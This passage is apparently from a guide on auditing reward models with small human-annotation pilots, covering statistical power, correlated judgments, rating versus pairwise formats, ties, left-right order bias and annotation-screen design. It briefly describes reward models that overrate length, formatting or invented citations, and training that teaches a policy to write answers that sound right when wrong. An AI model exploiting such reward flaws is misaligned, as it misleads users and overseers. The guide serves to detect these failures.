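Lee also tested whether a team would need fewer judgments if it first collected a few on every type of prompt, then collected the rest on the types with the largest margins. He proved that this can't substantially improve the worst case when the differences are spread evenly across types. In that case, the team should divide the judgments among types in proportion to their share of the prompts.

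Using two stages helps when a few types account for much of the difference. As a rule of thumb, if the team would keep the two types with the largest margins out of ten, those two should account for at least 30% of the total squared margin, which is 1.5 times their 20% share of the types. When Lee replayed existing judgments, the method didn't help on Chatbot Arena. On MT-Bench, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain in a few comparisons.

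The first stage also requires many judgments for a small batch. Lee suggests at least 10 × log(m) for each of m types, so ten types would need about 23 each, or 230 in total.

#### What carries over to a reward model

Lee compared models that write responses, but his formula applies to any choice between two options. With one independent judgment for each of the 60 top-against-median pairs in the invented batch, the team has a 90% chance of detecting a preference for the top-scored responses if people choose them about 71% of the time. If people choose them only 60% of the time, the team will usually fail to detect the preference.

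The margins he found may not carry over to a pilot. A pilot compares responses from one policy, which are probably closer in quality than those in Chatbot Arena, where the models compared often differ greatly in ability.

His two-stage method would also need to change. If δ measures how far the agreement rate is from one half, the largest margins will often belong to the pair types the reward model ranks best. A team looking for failures should spend its second stage on the types with the lowest agreement. It should then estimate their error rates from new pairs, because the lowest of several noisy agreement rates is probably too low by chance.

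For many questions in an audit, one half is the wrong comparison. To find out whether length matters, the team has to compare the agreement rate on pairs with a large length difference to the rate on other pairs. For 90% power, each group needs about

10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

pairs, where p₁ and p₂ are the two agreement rates. Telling 70% from 60% takes 473 pairs in each group. With 78 pairs in one group and 102 in the other, the invented batch can reliably detect a gap of about 23 points, so it could reveal a severe length problem but would probably miss a modest one.

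Choosing between two good reward models takes far more pairs. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models predict individual users' preferences. On 1,074 pairs about society and culture, the three best models scored 75.5%, 75.0% and 73.6%. Miller recommends testing both models on the same items, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Even then, if the two models disagree on 20% of pairs, detecting a two-point gap in accuracy takes about 5,200 pairs. With 240 pairs, the gap would have to be at least about nine points to be detected.

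### Why several judgments of one pair are not independent

The hypothetical batch produces 720 judgments, but the team learns less from them than it would from 720 judgments of different pairs. If one response in a pair contains an obvious mistake, all three annotators will probably choose the other. The second and third judgments then add little information about how the reward model does on other pairs.

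Statisticians measure this with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

m is the number of judgments per pair, and ρ measures how similar judgments of the same pair are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than judgments of different pairs, and 1 if they are identical. With three annotators per pair and ρ at 0.4, the design effect is 1.8, so 720 judgments are equivalent to 400 independent ones. A simple and safe approach is to take the majority choice for each pair and use the number of pairs as n in the Wilson formula. For the random part of the invented batch, n is the 120 pairs, not the 360 judgments.

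Similar prompts cause the same problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a model on sets of 100 maths problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. The effect was much weaker for software tasks from the same code repository, where ρ was about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only as much information as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

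Error bars can be far too narrow if they ignore the correlation between responses that share a passage or prompt. Miller found that accounting for this correlation tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark, which asked several questions about the same passage. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), where repeated trials shared a prompt, intervals that accounted for it were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals.

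Correcting the error bars afterwards works poorly when there are only a few groups. With ten templates, Qiu tried resampling whole templates, and the resulting 95% intervals contained the right score only 85% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the standard correction gave intervals too narrow in small samples. Taking every pair from a different prompt is better, as the invented batch does. Lee's numbers assume this, since more than 99.9% of the prompts in his Chatbot Arena comparisons appeared only once for each pair of models. If his formula gives 263, the batch needs 263 pairs, and 88 pairs with three annotators each would not be enough.

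Judgments by the same annotator can be related too. If one person who dislikes bullet points ranks every pair, adding pairs won't remove the effect of that dislike. Even if ρ is only 0.01 among that person's judgments, by the design-effect formula they are worth at most 100 independent judgments, however many there are. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) modelled the same people rating many items, the number of ratings needed for a significant result on several measures rose from 500 to 2,500. A pilot should divide its pairs among several annotators.

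### Another pair or another annotator

Miller gives a formula for deciding how many times a model should answer each question, and it works equally well for annotators. With n pairs and K annotators per pair, the variance of the estimated rate is

(variance between pairs + variance between annotators / K) / n

Adding pairs reduces both parts, but adding annotators reduces only the second. Miller's example uses 1/12 for the first variance and 1/6 for the second. With 360 judgments, those values give the following standard errors:

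| Pairs | Annotators per pair | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 1 | 2.6 points |
| 180 | 2 | 3.0 points |
| 120 | 3 | 3.4 points |
| 60 | 6 | 4.3 points |

When estimating an overall rate, labeling a new pair helps more than labeling an old one again. Two studies of real annotations support this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many twice each. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared the two approaches at 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and found that spreading the labels across more items did better in all 15, significantly so in 14.

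*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found instead that, at a fixed budget, comparisons of two models could be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 responses to each. The studies probably disagree because they measured different things. One label per item is enough to estimate an average across many items, but it can't show how annotators are divided on any one item.

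Extra annotators help more when the team wants to read individual disagreements and find their causes. Suppose each annotator picks the response that most people prefer on 75% of pairs, and the reward model picks it on 80%. With one annotator and 120 pairs, the team should expect 42 disagreements, only 18 of them caused by the reward model. If the annotators' mistakes are independent, the majority choice of three would give about 35 disagreements, 20 of them caused by the reward model. Someone reading those 35 pairs is more likely to see what the reward model's errors have in common.

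Extra annotators also make sense when suitable pairs are scarce or expensive to produce. Every pilot needs some pairs judged by two or more people so the team can measure how often annotators agree.

The team could save money by starting with one annotator per pair and adding two more only where that annotator disagrees with the reward model. In the example above, this would take 204 judgments instead of 360. The team should then estimate the error rate from the first judgments alone. Including the later judgments would make the reward model look better than it is, because rechecking only the disagreements can remove errors from the count but never add any.

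Another option is to collect more responses to each prompt. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found in simulations that this made test results better at predicting a reward model's performance in best-of-n sampling, although the benefit of adding more responses shrank quickly. It did not significantly improve predictions of how the reward model would perform when a policy was trained against it.

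### Testing many suspected failures

A team that has read a few hundred responses may suspect 20 different failures. If none is real and the team tests each at the 5% level, it will get one false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests must be significant at 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it raises the constant in Lee's formula from 2.63 to 4.63, so detecting a margin of 0.20 takes 116 judgments instead of 66. Arawjo warns that some corrections are stricter than necessary, and Bonferroni can be too strict when many of the tests use the same pairs.

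Testing for fewer failures takes fewer pairs. Before seeing any rankings, the team can write down the two or three failures it most wants to check, and correct for only that many tests. It can test any other pattern it notices on new pairs. Testing a pattern on the pairs that suggested it proves little, because the team picked out the pattern for being unusually strong there. If the team tests 20 suspicions at the 5% level and all are wrong, about one will pass by chance, and that one has only a 5% chance of passing again on new pairs.

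## Choosing between ratings, pairwise choices and rankings

The sample sizes above assume that an annotator picks the better of two responses. A team can also let annotators score each response, declare a tie, say how much better one response is, or rank several responses. The format affects which of the reward model's errors show up.

| Format | What the annotator does | What the team gets for a pair |
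|---|---|---|
| Single scores | Gives each response a number, such as 1 to 5 | Two numbers, which may be equal |
| Forced choice | Picks one of two responses | A winner |
| Choice with a tie option | Picks one or calls them equal | A winner or a tie |
| Graded choice | Picks one and marks how much better it is | A winner and a strength |
| Ranking | Puts four or more responses in order | A winner for every pair in the set |

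Ratings can show that both responses are bad, which pairwise choices can't. But one annotator's 3 may be another's 4, so the same person should rate both responses in a pair. Pairwise choices avoid this problem because each annotator only compares the responses with each other.

### What a ranking adds

A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6, five give 10 and nine give 36. Ranking also saves reading, since an annotator who judged the six pairs separately would read twelve responses instead of four. Picking only the best of four, as annotators did in the 2019 experiments, gives three of the six comparisons.

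The pairs in a ranking are not independent. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, A must also rank above C. Three separate pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, but three responses can be ranked in only six. The other two outcomes are circles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A ranking can't record a circle, though this may be a small loss. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), experts compared paintings two at a time, and between 0.10% and 4.47% of each expert's triples broke the expected order.

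For an audit, the more serious problem is that one error by the reward model can count several times. Suppose annotators rank four responses, and the reward model puts their last choice first but orders the other three correctly. It then disagrees with the annotators on three of the six pairs, all because of one response.

Ranking four responses to each of 40 prompts would give 240 pairs, the same number as the invented batch gets from 240 prompts. If the correlation ρ between results on the same prompt is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the 240 pairs give as much information as 120 independent pairs. A safe approach is to calculate one agreement rate per prompt and treat the 40 prompts as the sample.

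### When ratings and choices contradict each other

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compares ratings with pairwise choices on the same 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Four crowd workers rated each response on its own from 1 to 7, and four others saw each pair and chose one response or "equal". To compare the two formats, the researchers combined three workers' judgments in each and counted the higher-rated response in a pair as the winner.

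| Result for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same answer | 40.6% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

The paper emphasises that ratings and pairwise choices disagree about 60% of the time, but in three quarters of those cases one format produced a tie. When both produced a winner, the winners were opposite about a third of the time. That is still enough to mislead a pilot, because a reward model that matched every pairwise choice would appear wrong on about a third of these decisive pairs if the team tested it against the ratings.

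Some of the conflict may come from the people rather than the format, since thirteen workers did the rating and thirteen others did the comparing. Workers also disagreed within a format. One worker matched the majority of three others on only 62.7% of comparisons, even with half credit when just one side said "equal". The contradictory pairs tended to be close in quality, where noise matters most.

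In another test, annotators saw both responses together and scored each from 1 to 7. The winners still differed from those in the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. This suggests that seeing the responses side by side changes the judgment, whether the annotator gives a number or a choice. But two independent sets of separate ratings would also disagree on many pairs, so part of the 58% must be noise.

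It is unclear which qualities annotators value more when rating responses than when comparing them. In one example in the paper, annotators who compared two responses liked the dense one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. According to the paper's abstract, the tendency is the opposite, and raters favor density while comparers favor accuracy.

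The format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. They measured how often the picks beat answers from an older OpenAI model, compared with responses chosen at random:

| How people judged the picks | Gain with the rating-trained model | Gain with the choice-trained model |
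|---|---|---|
| Choices | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The choice-trained model was clearly ahead when the models were evaluated with choices, but about level with the other model when they were evaluated with ratings. A team that audits a reward model in a different format from its training labels should therefore expect the change of format to cause some disagreements.

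### Scores and graded choices from the same people

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of different annotators by having the same people rate and compare the responses. Three to five people scored both responses in each pair on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then picked one of six grades, from the first response being much better to the second being much better. They couldn't call a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

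The difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the graded choice. This is much closer agreement than Bansal and colleagues found, but it probably overstates how well the formats match, because annotators scored the responses and chose between them in the same task, with both in view. Someone who has just scored one response higher is likely to choose it.

Even so, the scores missed many small differences. When two responses had equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Two responses can both deserve a 3 even when one is slightly better. Strong preferences were easier to see in the scores, and 93.4% of them came with a difference of 3 or 4 points.

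Removing the tie option still left some pairs without a clear winner. On 22% of the pairs, the annotators' choices averaged out to zero, for instance because two people slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. The researchers excluded these pairs from training, along with the 10% on which annotators disagreed most. A pilot should keep both groups, because a reward model is overconfident if it scores two responses far apart when people disagree about which is better.

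Because both formats covered the same responses, Wang and colleagues could also compare them as training data. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark described above:

| Training data and method | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strength as a minimum score gap | 91.5 |
| Choices, with stronger preferences weighted more | 92.7 |
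| The same, starting from the score-trained model | 93.7 |

The strength of a preference was useful only when the researchers used it as a weight, and all the differences are small.

### What forcing a choice does to ties

Wang and colleagues left out the tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what this costs. They used an older extension of the Bradley-Terry formula:

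P(A wins) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θ e^r(B))

The formula for P(B wins) is the same with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. When θ is 1, there are no ties, and higher values make ties more common.

Suppose θ is 2 and A's true score is 1 point higher than B's. A wins 57.6% of the time, B wins 15.5%, and 26.9% are ties. If annotators have to choose and pick at random when they see no difference, A gets half the ties and wins 71.0%. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, 71.0% corresponds to a gap of 0.90, so the forced choices make the preference look 10% weaker than it is.

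For small gaps, their result means that forcing a choice shrinks the measured gap by about t², where t is the share of exactly equal pairs that annotators would call ties. The gap shrinks by 44% when t is two thirds, by 11% when t is one third, and by only 4% when t is 20%, which is close to the 21% that Lee found among closely matched models. This shrinkage is minor for most pilots, and forcing a choice never changes which response people prefer on average.

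All of this assumes that annotators break ties at random. If they tend to break ties in favor of one kind of response, forced choices can show a preference they don't have. In the invented batch, suppose annotators see no difference in 18 of the 60 length pairs and divide the other 42 evenly. If they pick the longer response in 14 of the 18 ties, it wins 35 of the 60 pairs, or 58%. A reward model that overrates length would then agree with annotators more often, and the team might mistake its bias for accuracy.

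There is little data on how people break ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu had language models label the ties in their experiments because human datasets with ties were scarce and new labels were expensive. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that no substantial preference dataset included annotated ties at the time, and that labelling guidelines usually ruled them out.

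A team that allows ties has to decide how to count them. Lee compares three methods: dropping ties, giving half a vote to each side, and counting every tie against one side. Suppose annotators call 24 of the 120 random pairs ties, and the reward model agrees with them on 67 of the other 96:

| How the team counts ties | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Drops them | 70% |
| Counts each as half an agreement | 66% |
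| Counts each as a disagreement | 56% |

Lee warns that dropping ties gives a best-case result, because ties are most common where the real difference is small. The team should decide how to handle ties before seeing the results, and report how many there were. It should also check the reward model's score gaps on the tied pairs, since a large gap on a pair that people judged equal is evidence of a reward-model error.

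### Ratings and comparisons by the same experts

Zhao and colleagues had the same people judge the same items using both ratings and pairwise choices. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting worked in three groups of five, each with 50 paintings. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of paintings on the same qualities, with a tie option.

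Rankings built from comparisons were more consistent than those built from scores, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697. Kendall's W runs from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones. This isn't a fair test of the two methods, because each painting got one score per quality from each expert but appeared in about 24 comparisons.

A fairer test is to convert the scores into choices on the same 612 pairs. All five experts still agreed more often when they compared the paintings directly (42.4% of pairs) than when their choices were inferred from scores (28.7%). However, they already knew the paintings by the time they compared them directly.

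The experts spent about 108 hours on comparisons and only 7 on scores, mostly because they made many more comparisons. A comparison took about 42 seconds on average and scoring one painting took about 34, so scoring both paintings in a pair took longer than comparing them. In the invented batch, each pair has its own prompt and each response appears only once, so pairwise choices would probably take less time than ratings there too.

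For ranking a fixed set of items, scores from more people can be a better use of money than pairwise comparisons from fewer people. Rankings from three experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.910 with the full panel's scores, while rankings from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the full panel's comparisons. Three experts could finish their scoring in about a fifth of the time one expert needed for all the comparisons.

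The experts also used the rating scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each expert's scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. A tie option has a similar problem. One expert never used it, while another used it for 25.7% of comparisons. Experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the group.

### A small batch that exposed a faulty scale

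A pilot can also show that the rating format isn't working. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a reward model to judge the questions reviewers ask about research papers. At first, annotators scored each question from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. A quarter of the way through, the researchers found that more than 85% of the scores were 1 or 5.

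With so few scores in the middle, the five-point scale worked almost like a yes-or-no choice. Two questions that both get a 5 can't be ranked, however different they are. If 85% of scores are at the ends, half of them 1s and half 5s, two unrelated questions will get the same score at least 36% of the time, and more often if the split is uneven.

Sharma and colleagues replaced the scale with three yes-or-no questions, one for each quality. This simplified the task but didn't recover the lost detail. The ratings may have clustered at the ends of the scale because the questions being rated really were either very good or very bad, or because the annotators didn't know how to use the middle. The annotators were the paper's authors, so inexperience with the subject probably doesn't explain the clustering.

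*SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, describes the same trade-off: labels are noisy for borderline cases on multi-point scales and for similar videos in forced choices. It cites an earlier system whose yes-or-no checklists reached about 89% agreement but gave less detailed rankings. High agreement on yes-or-no questions can be partly luck, because two people who each answer yes at random 90% of the time will agree on about 82% of items.

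After the first 50 or so scores, the team can take a few minutes to count how often each annotator has used each number. If nearly all the scores fall on just one or two numbers, the team should change the scale before paying for the rest.

### Ten pairs recorded three ways

Suppose one annotator judges ten pairs from the invented batch in all three formats. In each pair, the reward model scores response A higher, so every choice of B is a disagreement.

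| Pair | Reward model's score gap | Annotator's scores (A, B) | Forced choice | Graded choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4, 4 | A | A slightly better |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3, 3 | B | B slightly better |
| 3 | 0.4 | 4, 4 | B | B slightly better |
| 4 | 0.6 | 4, 3 | A | A slightly better |
| 5 | 0.9 | 4, 3 | A | A better |
| 6 | 1.2 | 5, 3 | A | A better |
| 7 | 1.5 | 5, 2 | A | A much better |
| 8 | 2.4 | 2, 5 | B | B much better |
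| 9 | 2.8 | 1, 4 | B | B much better |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1, 1 | A | A slightly better |

The forced choices agree with the reward model on six pairs and disagree on four. The reward model's own probabilities predict about 7.5 agreements, so the total is unremarkable. Pairs 8 and 9 stand out for their large score gaps, because the annotator chose B when the reward model gave A a 92% and a 94% chance of winning. But the forced choices don't show whether the annotator strongly preferred B or was almost undecided.

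Graded choices help the team decide which pairs to read first. Pairs 2 and 3 are close calls for both the annotator and the reward model, so the team can learn little from them. The annotator found B much better in pairs 8 and 9, so the team should start with those. If both A responses agree with a mistake in the user's question, the team has a suspected failure to test on new pairs.

The scores also identify pairs 8 and 9. They turn pairs 1, 2, 3 and 10 into ties, but they show that both responses in pair 10 are very bad. The reward model gives that pair its largest gap, and training would push the policy toward a response that the annotator considers almost worthless. The forced choice counts the pair as a success, and the graded choice shows only that the reward model was too confident.

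A ranking of five responses to a single prompt would also give ten pairs. It could show how the reward model orders answers to that prompt, but the team could not tell whether a failure it found there also affects other prompts.

### Matching the format to the question

| What the team wants to know | Suitable format |
|---|---|
| How often the reward model agrees with people | Choice with a tie option |
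| Which disagreements are serious | Graded choice |
| Whether the highest-scored responses are any good | Scores, or an option to reject both responses |
| Whether the reward model can pick the best of several responses | Ranking of four or more |
| Whether a response has a specific fault, such as an invented citation | Yes-or-no question |

For the invented batch, a graded choice with a tie option is a good default. When an annotator marks a tie, the team can also ask which response they would pick if forced to choose. Recording both answers lets the team check whether annotators settle ties by picking the longer response. The team could also ask for scores on the 60 top-against-median pairs, since a response can beat the median and still be poor.

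This advice rests mostly on indirect evidence. These studies measured how well the formats agreed with each other, how consistent the annotators were, or how well the labels worked for training, but not how many reward-model failures each format exposed. Zhao and colleagues studied paintings, and Bansal and colleagues limited the responses in their 500 pairs to 128 tokens, which is much shorter than many answers people now judge. None of the studies compared people's rankings of four or more language-model responses with the same people's judgments of separate pairs.

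A team that is unsure which format to use can compare two of them on 30 pairs. The same annotators judge each pair in both formats a few days apart, with half of them starting in each format. If the formats give opposite winners on 10 of the 30 pairs, the Wilson interval for the conflict rate is 19% to 51%. That is too wide for a precise estimate, but the team would learn, before paying for the other 210 pairs, that its choice of format matters.

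## Designing the annotation screen and the instructions

After choosing a rating format, a team must decide what to show annotators and what to ask them to value, and both decisions can change the rankings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of behavioural research in which people formed preferences on the spot from contextual cues and understood identical questions differently. On an annotation screen, these cues include the side a response appears on, its formatting and the wording of the question. If they lead annotators to favour the same responses that a faulty reward model overrates, the pilot will not reveal the fault.

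### Left-right order

In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. Most of the gap came from slight preferences (18.5% for Response 2 and 14.8% for Response 1). The researchers offer two explanations: stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may favour whatever they read last. Randomising the order of the responses would have ruled out the first explanation.

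Other evidence on whether answer order affects people's judgments is mixed. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study of human and language-model judges, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the two options swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. *Style Over Substance* (2023) reports that answer order affected human decisions.

The effect of response order is probably small, but it is easy to remove. Among the HelpSteer2 pairs with a winner, Response 2 won 53%. At that rate, if the team with the invented batch always put the top-scored response second and people had no real preference, that response would win about 32 of the 60 top-against-median pairs instead of 30. The team should put the top-scored response first in exactly half the pairs and second in the other half. Tossing a coin for each pair is less reliable, because about one time in six it would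 give a split of 36 to 24 or more uneven.

A team can also measure the effect on its own annotators by having them judge the same pairs in both orders, as people did for 15 pairs in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023). Some answers will change only because annotators are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged identical pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. An annotator who changes their answer after a swap has picked the same side twice. Inconsistency alone would split these cases about evenly between left and right, so if nearly all of them are on the right, the side is affecting the choice.

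Order can matter far more for a model that reads both responses together. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes one such model, whose developers first tested it with the preferred reply always in first place. It scored 94.9%. When they tried both orders, the model chose whichever reply came first in 75.8% of pairs. They separated the two influences like this:

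content part = ½ [s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order part = ½ [s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

Here c is the reply people preferred, r is the one they rejected, and s is the model's score for the pair in the order shown, with a positive score favouring the first reply. Suppose s(c, r) is 3 and s(r, c) is 1. The content part is 1, so the model leans toward c, but the order part is 2, so it picks whichever reply is shown first. On average, the order part was 1.5 times as large as the content part.

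A team auditing a generative reward model or a language-model judge that compares two responses should run every pair in both orders, because the order can affect the result. A classic reward model doesn't need this check because it scores each response separately.

### What to show and what to hide

Annotators shouldn't see the reward model's scores, which response won the best-of-15 selection, or which part of the batch a pair belongs to. If a pilot compares several models, the screen should also hide which one wrote each response. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), people compared AI-generated answers, revised to explain less, with real answers from sites such as Reddit and Quora. They preferred the revised AI answers in 67.4% of comparisons, yet more often judged the real ones to be human-written. Whether an answer seems human is evidently separate from whether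 people like it, and showing a label would risk annotators mixing the two. The study didn't test labels, so it's unclear how much they would have changed people's choices.

Annotators should see whatever context the policy had. Cox (2026), in the 404 Media news report *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts. Their screen sometimes includes a summary of what the user has previously asked and, in some cases, where the user may live. Without this kind of context, an earlier detail that an answer uses correctly can look made up.

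Real prompts can also expose personal information to annotators. OpenAI filters it out before contractors see a prompt, but the company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through, and it instructs contractors in its guide to escalate such cases. A pilot that uses real prompts needs a button for reporting and skipping a pair.

Wang and colleagues asked their vendor to render markdown so that annotators saw tables and lists instead of the symbols that produce them. This makes sense if users will see rendered text, because raw asterisks would make a formatted response look worse than it is. Their guidelines also told annotators to prefer the better-formatted response when the prompt requested no particular format. A team that suspects its reward model overrates formatting shouldn't copy that rule, because annotators who followed it would agree with the faulty model. Wang and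 colleagues didn't compare rendered with raw text, so the size of the effect is unknown. A team could test this by showing 30 rendered pairs to one group of annotators and the same pairs as raw text to another, though so few pairs would reveal only a large difference.

### Long responses and claim-by-claim screens

To compare two long responses, an annotator has to read both, remember what each covered and find the differences. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built a screen that does some of this work. A language model splits each response into claims with one piece of information each. The screen shows less relevant claims in paler text and uses a keyword to link similar claims across the two responses. Annotators can still open the original responses.

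The researchers tested the new screen with 160 crowd workers, who each compared five pairs on it and five on an ordinary screen. They measured accuracy as agreement with the labels in HH-RLHF, an existing dataset of human preferences.

| | Ordinary screen | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Average time per pair | | 18 seconds longer |

When the researchers left out the workers who were always certain of their answers, the gain rose from 4.7 to 6.4 points.

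The extra 18 seconds per judgment is worthwhile for a small pilot, adding 3.6 hours across the 720 judgments in the invented batch. If annotators make independent mistakes, the majority choice of three people who are each 61.6% accurate is right about 67% of the time, so one person using DxHF would do almost as well as three without it.

However, the study used only ten conversations and excluded any that needed professional knowledge, so the gain might not carry over to other prompts. A second test with 36 people removed one feature at a time. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full screen, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the shading. With only 108 comparisons per version, these differences could easily be due to chance.

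A claim-by-claim screen also hides some of the failures a pilot is meant to find. Shi and colleagues say that the format doesn't suit judgments of tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that users might never read the text as a whole. Padding, flattery and an overconfident tone are much harder to notice in a list of separate claims. The language model behind the screen may also draw attention to the wrong claims.

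The team could use an ordinary screen for the ranking and reserve the claim view for a second look at factual responses. Putting the ordinary screen's choice buttons below both responses makes it harder for annotators to answer after reading only the opening paragraphs.

### Time to read and tools for checking facts

Annotators who don't read closely or check facts rely on appearance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common results: longer answers look more helpful, and people prefer a fluent wrong answer. *Style Over Substance* found both problems. Every group of judges leaned toward longer texts, experts the least. Crowd workers gave similar ratings to sets of answers with different factual errors, which suggests they weren't checking facts consistently. They still ranked the standard correct answers highest, so they weren't judging on appearance alone.

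If a reward model gives high scores to invented citations and annotators never look them up, the pilot will count the reward model's errors as successes.

Time limits make annotators less likely to check facts. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a newspaper report in which a contractor who rates Google's AI products describes doing dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. At 240 words a minute, an annotator needs five minutes to read two 600-word responses, which leaves five to check facts and decide. Two 1,500-word responses take more than twelve minutes to read, so the annotator would have to skim. A pilot is small enough to run without an upper time limit. The software can time each judgment so that the team can review the fastest ones. Shi and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than ten seconds per response.

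Annotators also need to be allowed to search the internet and paid for the time it takes. Wang and colleagues told theirs to search when unsure. By contrast, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the contractors on Project Lily flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy. That may be reasonable if another team checks the facts, but a pilot that copied the arrangement would miss most invented details because it would have no second team.

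For prompts with factual answers, the screen can ask annotators to choose once after reading both responses and again after looking up the facts. The first choice shows which response persuades people, and the second shows which one they prefer once they know more. Suppose annotators change their choice on 12 of 30 pairs. The Wilson interval for that rate is 25% to 58%, so appearance is misleading them on many pairs. If the reward model agrees with their first choices on those pairs, training against it will probably teach the policy to write answers that sound right even when they are wrong.

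### Help from a language model

An annotator can save time by asking a language model to check facts or pick the better response. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let annotators use search engines and language-model assistants when labelling preference pairs. They required annotators to search for factual questions and to check code by having a model run it. Annotators were not allowed to rely entirely on a model and remained responsible for the final judgment.

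Liu and colleagues report that human annotation and model annotation guided by human labels both contributed to the quality of their reward models. This supports using the two together to build training data, but it doesn't show whether an assistant changes what annotators prefer. Their process creates that risk because a language model writes a list of desirable qualities and a judging guideline for each pair before the annotator reads anything. Annotators can edit these, but they start from the model's description of a good answer.

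An assistant can pass on several kinds of bias:

- Order. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), an AI annotator agreed with people on 63.0% of pairs when the response people preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second. The model in the order experiment above leaned the other way, so a team can't assume which side an assistant will favour.
- Length. In *Style Over Substance*, GPT-4 leaned toward longer texts more than any group of people did. Newer assistants may lean less.
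- Picking a winner when neither response deserves to win. When both responses contained hallucinations, the language-model judge in *PARIKSHA* still chose one in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people.

If the assistant and the reward model share a bias, the assistant's help will make the reward model look better than it is. Suppose the reward model agrees with annotators' own judgments on 70% of pairs and with the assistant's on 90%. If annotators copy the assistant on a quarter of the pairs, measured agreement rises to 75%.

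Some companies ban annotators from using AI altogether. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a follow-up to the Project Lily report, describes contractors who lost their jobs for it. The people who review their work are not allowed to use AI either, including Grammarly and AI translation. An internal document warns these reviewers that AI-detection tools are unreliable, so they look for signs such as repeated words and very fast work.

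A total ban on outside tools is hard to enforce and rules out some useful checks. A narrower rule makes more sense for a pilot. Annotators may search the web and run code, but they may not ask a model which response is better. If they want help understanding a technical answer, they can ask a model about one claim at a time, without pasting in both responses.

Banning annotators from using AI won't make them careful. Another contractor told Cox that they themselves either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst response. If six people share the work equally and the other five agree with the reward model 70% of the time, one person choosing at random lowers the overall agreement rate to about 67%, and one who always chooses the response they think is worse lowers it to about 63%.

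### Written reasons and error labels

An annotator's choice shows which response lost but not why. In a preference dataset on Hugging Face, one annotator judged answers to a question about whether people should stop eating beef. The annotator marked two answers unacceptable for imposing an opinion and ranked another first because it clearly explained what influences people's decisions. With the ranking alone, a team might have attributed the result to length or formatting.

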